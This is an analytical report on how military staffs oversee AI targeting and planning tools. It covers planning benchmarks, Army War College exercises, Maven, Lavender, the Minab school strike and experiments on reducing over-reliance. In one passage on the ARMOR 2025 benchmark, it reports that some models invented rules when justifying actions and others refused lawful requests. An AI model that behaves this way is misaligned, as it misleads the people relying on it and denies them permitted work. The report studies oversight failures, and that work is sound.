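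At least 60 per cent of the failures to meet a requirement were outright omissions, and under 2 per cent were incorrect or unsupported statements. In one crisis, a brief written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 listed the Cuban government's weaknesses in one section and called for publishing evidence of killings in another, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the government's control. An operator could check every sentence of that brief, find each one correct, and still not notice that the explanation was missing.

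Experts also disagree about what counts as adequate. Four trained planners graded the same 190 items and split two against two on 26 of them. Their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI model that graded the full benchmark matched the planners' majority on 78 per cent of the items that had one, and adding it as a fifth grader lowered agreement only slightly, to 0.41. This is fairly good evidence that the AI applies the checklist much as planners do. However, neither the AI nor the planners saw the original documents while grading. If the experts who wrote the checklist had overlooked a danger to civilians, all five graders could have passed a brief that overlooked it too.

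The checklist includes items on civilians, such as whether the brief recognises the tension between protecting Cuban civilians now and preparing to overthrow their government later. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues break down the scores by model, planning step, importance and type of reasoning, but give no separate score for civilian harm. They have released all the items and grades, so other researchers could score the items on civilians separately. The benchmark could not score the downstream effects of a strike, however, because mission analysis ends before anyone has chosen a course of action.

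Other benchmarks focus on law and harm. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests language models for legal risk and moral harm in military decisions, so researchers can try to score harm separately from a plan's chance of success. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) found that models were better at spotting facts in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, than at applying proportionality under uncertainty. Some models invented rules when asked to justify an action, and others refused lawful requests. The paper recommends a separate checker that flags uncertainty and refers the decision to a person.

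### Staff officers with a flawed plan

Two exercises at the US Army War College come closer to showing what officers do with a flawed recommendation. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame in which a team asked Donovan, Scale AI's planning tool, for a solution. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the team took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one member said, "The machine said it was okay."

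By that point the team had evidence against the plan, so the remark looks like over-reliance. But it was a single remark, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. No other team received the same flawed plan from a human colleague, so the game can't show whether the plan was harder to abandon because it came from a machine. People often stick with the first idea proposed, whoever it comes from.

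In the other exercise, Army strategists in training worked on a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor the AI mentioned Taiwan, which the instructor thought the students should have considered. One exercise with GPT-4o, now an old model, is too little evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that such models cannot reason about the unforeseen, especially as the scenario did not mention Taiwan either. The exercise does show that people and an AI can overlook the same thing. The students were not simply deferring to the AI, since they rejected its aggressive proposal in favour of a much milder one.

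Officers may also turn to AI when they are least able to check its output. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes exercises at the Marine Corps' staff college in which a few students had a language model. They used it more when working outside their expertise. An Army artillery officer said he was much more eager to use it when he had to plan supplies or information operations. Students often asked one another instead of the model, which could help if one of them was a logistics officer.

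*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a staff of 14 students with two students who used AI agents. The pair finished in two hours, compared with about five for the staff. Their brief was rated 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. The AI brief lacked risk assessments, which the article attributes to gaps in the instructions. This omission was easy to see because there was a complete human brief for comparison, but a headquarters that had replaced the 14 planners would not have one.

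None of these exercises measured how often officers accept flawed plans. A civilian study, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), shows how to set up such a test. It planted plausible errors, such as unnecessary steps, in some AI-written plans for writing tasks and gave every participant the same plans to review.

### Chains of tools and the person at the end

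The Air Force's newer experiments combine several tools. In MASH, one tool recommended what to do about a target, another matched weapons to that action, and a third wrote the course of action. If each were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right about 73 per cent of the time. A later tool might catch an earlier mistake or produce a convincing plan based on it. The operator would have to judge all three steps, including some outside her authority. Ohlund explained in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that battle managers prepare space and cyber options for a general but cannot order them.

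MASH participants were supposed to test the software's logic and report its limits, which should have produced useful data on what they noticed. In July 2026 Ohlund said the analysis was continuing but early trends showed much faster decisions. Another DASH that month gave its teams ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that software measured each trial in real time, but the release gives no figures for valid plans or for flawed plans that people accepted.

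Standard military tests may not fill the gap. For *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices and interviewed experts. The paper covers agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and may keep a memory between tasks. Such a system can change after its test without a software update. It may also consult a source that the testers never saw, and parts that work separately may produce conflicting results when combined. A good test score is therefore weak evidence of how the system will behave in a war. Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, for example about a limited set of missions, if they keep monitoring the system in use and set an expiry date for the evidence.

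Richard and colleagues also warn that a person's presence does not guarantee oversight. When agents delegate work to one another, the operator has less time to step in and understands less of what the system is doing. They did not assess whether operators can supervise such systems, because that requires experiments with people, which their review did not cover. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents that will scan intelligence and present commanders with options, and promised to test it rigorously.

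## What investigations and strike records show about systems in use

Accidents in war show what operators do with an automated system when lives depend on it, and investigators can often compare what the system displayed with what its crew believed. But inquiries usually follow disasters and rarely cover cases where someone caught an error in time, so they are better evidence of how human review fails than of how often it does.

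### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, examined the data recorded by the ship's combat system. The airliner had been climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a military code and said the aircraft was descending towards them. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack may have distorted how they read the data.

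The system displayed the aircraft's height, speed and code, and the crew had to work out from these what kind of aircraft it was, so Kahn and colleagues slightly overstate its role when they say it identified the airliner correctly. The large screens in front of the captain did not show the height. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, and a sailor tried to check this against a list of scheduled flights but missed the entry. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, recalls that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

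During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computer of a Patriot air-defence battery misclassified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radar missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18 after another false classification.

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery crew had about a minute to decide and had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily ask anyone else what was flying nearby. The Tornado's own identification equipment had also failed, which removed another chance to notice the error.

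The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews had faced only nine ballistic missile attacks. A system that recognised all nine missiles but mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about 13 alarms, four of them for friendly aircraft. A crew who knew this would have good reason to want a second source to confirm an alarm before firing, but waiting for one could be fatal if the missile was real.

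Telling operators to trust the computer more might have saved Flight 655, but it would have made the Patriot errors more likely. Both crews needed a quick, reliable way to find out who was flying the aircraft.

### Maven's growth and the missing 1,980 people

Maven began as software for finding objects in drone video. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that American forces introduced it in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Google left the project in 2018 after protests, and Palantir took its place. Based on statements by senior officials, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that by the start of the war in February 2026, the Pentagon was relying on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

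American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war, or about one every 86 seconds. Staffs prepare most fixed targets in advance, so this rate does not show how long anyone had to review each one. If 20 people shared the list, they could spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. A commander could have looked briefly at every target but would not have had time to study what each building supplied with power.

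The claim that 20 people matched a cell of 2,000 comes from US Army 18th Airborne Corps exercises that Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University described in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). The corps hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision. The comparison covers how efficiently the two cells handled targets and does not show whether they made similar numbers of mistakes about civilians. The cell of 2,000 also worked in a real war rather than in exercises.

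Even if most of the 1,980 missing people did clerical work, some may have had knowledge that the smaller cell lacks. If one staff member in 500 understood power grids, a randomly chosen cell of 2,000 would almost certainly include at least one such person, while a cell of 20 would have only a 4 per cent chance. A commander can improve those odds by choosing an engineer for the cell or keeping one on call, but must first realise that the cell will need one.

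The public figures on Maven's accuracy are old. The Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Current models may be much better. The figures also measure object recognition in images, not whether Maven ranked the right building or used an out-of-date record of who was inside.

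Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence on a target and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. In July 2026 the American commander in the region reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran. A staff running out of targets might turn to ones it had considered less useful or less certain, but no public record shows whether this one did.

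### Lavender, Gospel and the rules for strikes

Israel's use of AI in Gaza since October 2023 shows how hard it is to distinguish operators' reliance on a tool from orders to use it. The Gospel system recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender marks people as suspected militants. For *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

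That check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male relative using a militant's phone or a policeman whose contacts resembled a fighter's. According to Abraham's sources, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90 per cent accurate, and then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If so, the officers were following a policy, and training on automation bias would have done little to change their behaviour.

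The Israeli army disputes this account. It says Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. In an experiment by Shereshevsky and colleagues, Israeli personnel trusted a machine's targets less than an analyst's. This is some evidence against the idea that these officers were simply too impressed by computers, though the participants were not working under wartime orders.

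Another reply is that commanders' rules are mostly to blame for the many civilian deaths. Abraham's sources said that in the early weeks, the army allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In December 2024, the *New York Times* reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. Under such rules, an operator could identify the target and estimate the civilian deaths correctly, and still approve a strike that killed the target's whole family.

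A calculation shows how much the rules can matter. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes on homes, each killing the intended person and five others, and the list is 90 per cent accurate. The strikes kill 510 civilians: the 500 others and 10 people wrongly marked as militants. With a perfect list, 100 strikes would still kill 500 civilians. If commanders kept the imperfect list but allowed only strikes that killed one other person, 100 strikes would kill 110 civilians.

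The software still mattered, because an army following a permissive rule kills more people when it has thousands of names than when it has a few hundred, and the officers said the system kept supplying more. But nobody outside the Israeli military has the records needed to estimate how many people would have died under the same rules without Lavender or Gospel.

### Somalia before and after Maven

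The record of strikes in Somalia is longer and covers periods before and after the introduction of Maven, an AI system, in December 2017. Airwars, a London group that records civilian harm, compared the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after Maven |
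|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from an increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from a higher death rate per strike. The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could plausibly be due to chance, because it compares about 9 such strikes with a little over 30.

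The rules also changed shortly before Maven arrived. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths per strike, even without AI.

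An analyst cannot separate these effects by date, because the looser rules already covered the last nine months of the period before Maven and all of the period after it. A better comparison would use strikes made in the same months and under the same rules, some with Maven's help and some without, but the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used it. Even with those records, a fair comparison would be difficult if staffs used Maven mainly for the harder cases.

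The figures therefore do not show that Maven killed more civilians, nor do they support the claim that it made targeting safer. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. The models may have been more accurate in Somalia, because their developers had trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from there.

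A correct detection can still lead to a wrong decision, as one attack in Syria may show. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi recounts that the attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, but the people who attacked it did not know who was inside.

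### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and a local prosecutor later lowered the official figure to 156.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. Outsiders can examine satellite images, videos and witnesses' accounts, but almost everything known about what happened inside the American military comes from anonymous officials. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) combines both kinds of evidence. Zachary Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* follows up an earlier CNN report on warnings that commanders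 bypassed.

In September 2026, Bloomberg published the most detailed account of Maven's role, based on people involved in the internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* is based on a *Los Angeles Times* report on the databases. The *Los Angeles Times* report includes a reply that the Defense Intelligence Agency gave to Bloomberg, so it may also be a Bloomberg story. If it is, the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

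Satellite images give the site's early history, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school building is part of a Revolutionary Guard compound | Satellite images (The New Arab) |
| 2016 | A fence separates the building from the base, and it has its own entrance | Satellite images (The New Arab) |
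| 2019 | An analyst records the change in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed officials (The Decoder, Associated Press) |
| Before the strike | Senior officers receive warnings that intelligence on targets is badly out of date | Unnamed sources (Cohen) |
| Before the strike | Maven recommends the site as a target for the first day | People involved in the review (EconoTimes) |
| 28 February, about 9:40 a.m. | Bombs begin to fall on Tehran, and the school later calls parents | Reconstruction from interviews and other sources (Associated Press) |
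| 28 February, about 11:15 to 11:30 a.m. | Missiles hit the school while parents are collecting children | Witnesses and news reports (Airwars) |
| Within a week | An initial damage assessment indicates that the United States was responsible | Unnamed sources (Cohen) |
| March | The Pentagon announces an independent investigation | Public announcement (Cohen) |
| April | The investigator submits a report to Central Command, which runs the war | Members of Congress (Cohen) |

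The evidence that an American strike hit the school is strong, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility and President Trump has said, "I don't think it was us." A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles hit the school and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. A US official told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026).

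Early accounts conflicted on what planners thought the building was. One source told the Washington Post (2026) that it was on the target list as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the strike had missed it. Later accounts mostly agree that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. If that is right, the missiles hit the site the planners had chosen.

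### The note and the warnings

The analyst who noticed the change in 2019 used a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. A US official told the Associated Press that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

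Identifying the site as a school did not require the 2019 note. Recent images showed walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The school also appeared in Iranian business listings. Officers are expected to verify old Defense Intelligence Agency information on a target with newer imagery or data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

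According to *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026), three sources told CNN that messages had also warned senior officers that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". Two sources said the officers ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The warnings apparently concerned old information in general, and no public account says anyone told the commanders about this school.

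A general warning can be enough to justify a check. Suppose that 200 of the first day's 1,000 targets rested on records more than five years old, and that 1 in 100 of those sites had since become a civilian building with 100 people inside. Two strikes would then hit such buildings and might kill up to 200 people. If comparing old and new images took 15 minutes per site, five analysts could check all 200 sites in a ten-hour day. These numbers are invented, but the work seems small compared with the harm it could prevent.

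Commanders could have started the checks earlier or left the oldest entries for a later day without postponing the opening attack. They might reply that a postponement would have lost them surprise, which would be a good reason not to delay the whole operation for one building.

### Two explanations for the strike

Bloomberg's report supports over-reliance as an explanation. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. People involved in the review said that some Central Command staff had trusted such recommendations too much. Maven had shortened work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had reduced its number of civilian-harm specialists, and they did not assess the site.

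A person who selects a site from an old list knows that the list is old. The same entry may look more reliable after Maven has ranked it beside fresh intelligence and matched it to a weapon, even though nobody has looked at the building again. This is a plausible way that confidence in Maven could have done harm, but Bloomberg's sources described overconfidence only in general. At least in the published summaries, they did not identify the officer who reviewed the school or describe what that officer saw on screen.

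In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor in March, Albergotti (2026) attributed the strike to people and their records. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that the compound had probably been on a target list built up over decades. Analysts had missed subtle changes in the images and public information about the school, or had failed to enter what they found. Reviewers would have rechecked the target in the day or two before the strike, but without older images to compare, they would have had little reason to doubt it.

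Albergotti adds that AI was mostly meant for unknown or moving targets and would have been unlikely to make this mistake. A program that compared images or searched the internet might have identified the school. But if Bloomberg's account is correct, the program the staff had recommended the school as a target. Albergotti's argument supports building a better check, but it does little to defend the system in use that morning.

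Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but it could be right in the narrow sense that software has not malfunctioned if it correctly copies a false record. The software can still contribute to a disaster if it makes the false record easier to act on or does not show users how old the record is.

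The role of Claude, the language model Anthropic supplied for Maven, is also unclear. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the *New York Times* account carried by the Oman Observer says that it does not directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision, and none of the published accounts claims otherwise, but a person can make that decision without looking at a recent picture of the building.

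### Which safeguard failed

The accounts put the failure at different points, partly because they describe different people.

| Account | Notice | Check | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance on Maven (Bloomberg) | Staff may have missed the error because they trusted the recommendation | Confidence and haste seem to have replaced a fresh look at the site | No report that anyone tried |
| Human and database failure (Semafor) | Reviewers had no older images and did not know about the school | Without suspicion, they may never have asked for closer analysis | The question never arose |
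| Bypassed warnings (CNN) | Senior officers knew that much of the intelligence was old | They went ahead without the re-vetting | They overrode the warnings instead of the target |

These explanations can all be partly true. Somebody failed to update a record, software then used the record in a recommendation, and senior officers approved a list after hearing that much of it was old. People had a chance to check the database, so it is not solely to blame. The officers' trust in Maven may not fully explain the approval either, because they might have approved the same compound from a paper list.

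Whether Maven changed the outcome depends on what the staff would have done without it. With slower tools, they might have prepared fewer targets for the first day and left out a minor compound in Minab, or given the reviewers more time. They might also have used the same old list and skipped the same checks. Nothing made public so far settles this. It would help to know how many sites with equally old records the staff removed from the list, and whether people caught such errors before they began using Maven.

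"Over-reliance" fits the commanders if the CNN report is right, because they had evidence that called for checking. The term is harder to apply to a junior reviewer who saw a recent image, a "Revolutionary Guard" label and no warning. She may have trusted the label too much, or she may never have been given a reason to question it. Automation bias is a more specific claim, since it requires that Maven's recommendation replaced a search she would otherwise have made.

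The error in Minab was visible from above, unlike the danger to the town's water in the substation example. Recognising a playground requires no engineering training, so a non-specialist with a recent photograph and a few minutes might have saved the children. The strike is strong evidence that a staff can miss contextual knowledge that someone in its own organisation has, but it provides little evidence of whether operators can foresee downstream effects.

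### The inquiry

Militaries can reduce such errors only if they find out about them. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that incidents often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. He thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

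The first two stages of the Pentagon's damage assessment in Minab took less than a week. In a third stage, analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence to explain what happened and how it affected the wider mission. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered this review as of early July. An official told him that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, while another source said that both could have gone ahead at the same time.

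Within a month of the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and given details. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported that lawmakers were still demanding the Pentagon's findings on the Minab strike four and a half months after it happened. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections.

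The delay may have affected later strikes as well as public accountability. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, and what they learned could have helped other officers avoid the same mistake. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see this material while commanders were still launching strikes against Iran.

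## What has been tried to reduce over-reliance and supply missing knowledge

After the Minab strike, US Central Command changed its targeting software and how its staff review targets, but nobody has published a test of those changes. Researchers have tested other remedies on students, doctors and online volunteers. Most make people think harder about a recommendation or show them how far to trust it, which can help them check and override it. Very few trials cover remedies that might help an operator notice a missing fact, such as adding an engineer to the planning team or warning the operator that a record is old.

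### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. For a quarter of the meals, a simulated AI failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing the wrong one. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others first had to answer by themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button. Researchers call such hurdles cognitive forcing functions because they are meant to interrupt quick, habitual decisions.

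| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice behind a hurdle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the hurdles more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without any AI still did much better. Accuracy across all the meals hardly changed. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people who faced a hurdle chose correctly about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for those who saw the advice immediately. A headquarters might accept losing some good advice to catch more errors if a flawed plan would kill many people and rejecting a sound one would only cause a short delay.

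None of the three hurdles worked significantly better than the others, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants found the designs with hurdles more complex. Those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so an armed force that chose software by user satisfaction could pick the more dangerous design.

Other researchers have studied asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Agudo and co-workers (2024) found that people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with wrong advice if they saw it before forming a view. In experiments by Cabitza and co-workers (2023), radiologists and cardiologists made better diagnoses overall when they saw the AI's answer first, but wrong advice also influenced them more.

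An officer who writes down her own view of the substation can compare it with the tool's answer, which should make overriding the tool easier. But if she doesn't know about the pumps, her view will leave out the water too. When the tool's answer then matches hers, she may become more confident, as Holbrook's students did when the robot agreed with them.

The trial closest to plan review is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, by Ahana Ghosh and colleagues. Its 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans for tasks such as summarising a news article or tidying up meeting minutes, along with drafts based on those plans. Three of the five plans contained a planted flaw: a wrong step, a missing step or unnecessary steps. One group had to pick a step and identify what the AI had assumed. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed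 or changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

The paper concludes that the question about assumptions was the most effective at reducing over-reliance. However, it was significantly better only than the what-if question, and no group relied on the AI significantly less than the control group. A further analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, is hard to interpret because it reverses two of the raw results. It gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy instead of the highest, and it shows people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones instead of worse. The analysis may have swapped right and wrong answers, in which case it would favour the question about assumptions, but the published results do not settle whether the question works.

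Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, but the group that answered it accepted flawed plans most often, so users' opinions were again a poor guide to what reduces over-reliance.

A language model generated the suggested answers to the question about assumptions, although participants could add their own. A planning tool that omits the water from a plan may also omit it from the list of the plan's assumptions. A direct question such as "Who else uses this power?" would help the officer more, but someone who knows about power grids would have to add it to the form.

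### Explanations and warnings about accuracy

An explanation could help an operator check a recommendation by showing her where the reasoning went wrong. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Groups of about 100 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered the law-school questions that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82 per cent right and the AI alone got 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence level got 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation got 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either.

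For the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when that answer was right and harmed them when it was wrong. This makes sense because the explanation gives reasons for the answer in both cases, and a reader who cannot judge those reasons may find them convincing. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people also treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent.

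On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, which may have taught them to be wary. An explanation therefore seems safer for someone who already knows enough to see the error.

Bansal's group also tried presenting the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with uncertain advice, but people who doubt the AI still have to find the right answer themselves, and the change did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the confidence level alone.

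Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make an answer much easier to check than to work out, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For the officer, a diagram of everything connected to the substation would be more useful than a paragraph on why the railway needs power. Citations may help too. In an experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), language models' explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while people over-relied less when an answer included sources or its explanation contradicted itself. But the dermatology trial by Chanda and colleagues showed that doctors can abandon a right answer because they think a citation supports the model.

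The evidence on whether it helps to show people an AI's confidence is mixed. People in Bansal's experiment did well when they saw it, but every group that saw the AI's advice also saw its confidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the confidence helped. In Buçinca's experiment, telling people when the AI was unsure did not make a significant difference. A confidence level also covers only what the model tried to predict, which may not include the water supply.

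Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave six written cases to 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark score and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light signal. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

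The doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. This gain is about half the 14 points by which flawed advice lowered doctors' scores in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, though the two trials used different doctors and probably different models.

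The trial tested the benchmark score and the traffic light together. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect, because a doctor cannot tell from an overall score which of six recommendations is wrong. The light also gave doctors information that the comparison group lacked, so the trial is evidence for getting a second opinion as much as for warning people to be careful.

### Training in AI and training in the subject

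The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. The endorsing governments promise to teach users and approving officers what military AI systems can and cannot do, partly to reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not call for teaching officers about power grids.

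It is hard to say how well such training works, because neither the West Point study nor the trial in Pakistan of doctors trained to use AI isolated the training's effect.

Briefer interventions have had mixed results:

- In an experiment on choosing job applicants, Kupfer and co-workers (2023) found that people checked more carefully after learning that the AI could make errors.
- Rezazade Mehrizi and co-workers (2023) gave radiologists positive or negative information about an AI before they read mammograms, with no significant overall effect.
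- Tatasciore and Loft (2025) gave students feedback to help them calibrate their trust in a system for managing uncrewed vehicles, and it did not help.

Reminding people that they are responsible may not help much either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, but in Kupfer's study, emphasising responsibility made no significant difference to how carefully participants checked.

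Training in the subject itself looks more promising. Kücking and co-workers (2024) had 210 nurses and doctors assess wounds with an AI, and those with training in wound care agreed less often with its wrong advice. The researchers did not assign that training at random, so people with an aptitude for wound care may have been more likely to seek it.

*The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (Dikmen and Burns, 2022) tested more directly whether non-specialists can use knowledge supplied by experts. In this small experiment, 40 university students chose loans to invest in with help from an AI. Students who were also given knowledge that experts had identified as relevant to lending relied less on the AI when it was wrong. Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reports that adding expert knowledge can also improve performance.

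This is probably the best trial evidence that someone can supply a non-specialist's missing knowledge without replacing her. However, the trial involved only 40 students making simulated investments, and the researchers could work out beforehand what knowledge would be useful.

A planning staff could try something similar with a one-page guide to each type of target. The page on substations might list pumps, sewage works and hospitals as things they often supply, with a question about how long each could run without mains power. Reading it would take a few minutes and might make the officer more likely to notice the problem, but without local facts it might only make her suspicious of every substation.

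### Civilian-harm specialists in the planning team

In 2022, the Pentagon adopted a plan to put people with this kind of knowledge into its commands. About 200 people worked on the programme, called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, including about 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, ProPublica reported in March 2026. Before an operation, they were supposed to map civilian infrastructure and movements and update the no-strike list of places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces must not attack. After an attack that harmed civilians, they helped work out what had gone wrong.

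The programme collapsed in 2025 after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 per cent of it was gone and that most commands had at most one adviser. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, although the command later restored a few posts for the Iran campaign. The Center of Excellence still exists because closing it requires congressional approval, but Wes Bryant, a former adviser there, said it had no mission or budget.

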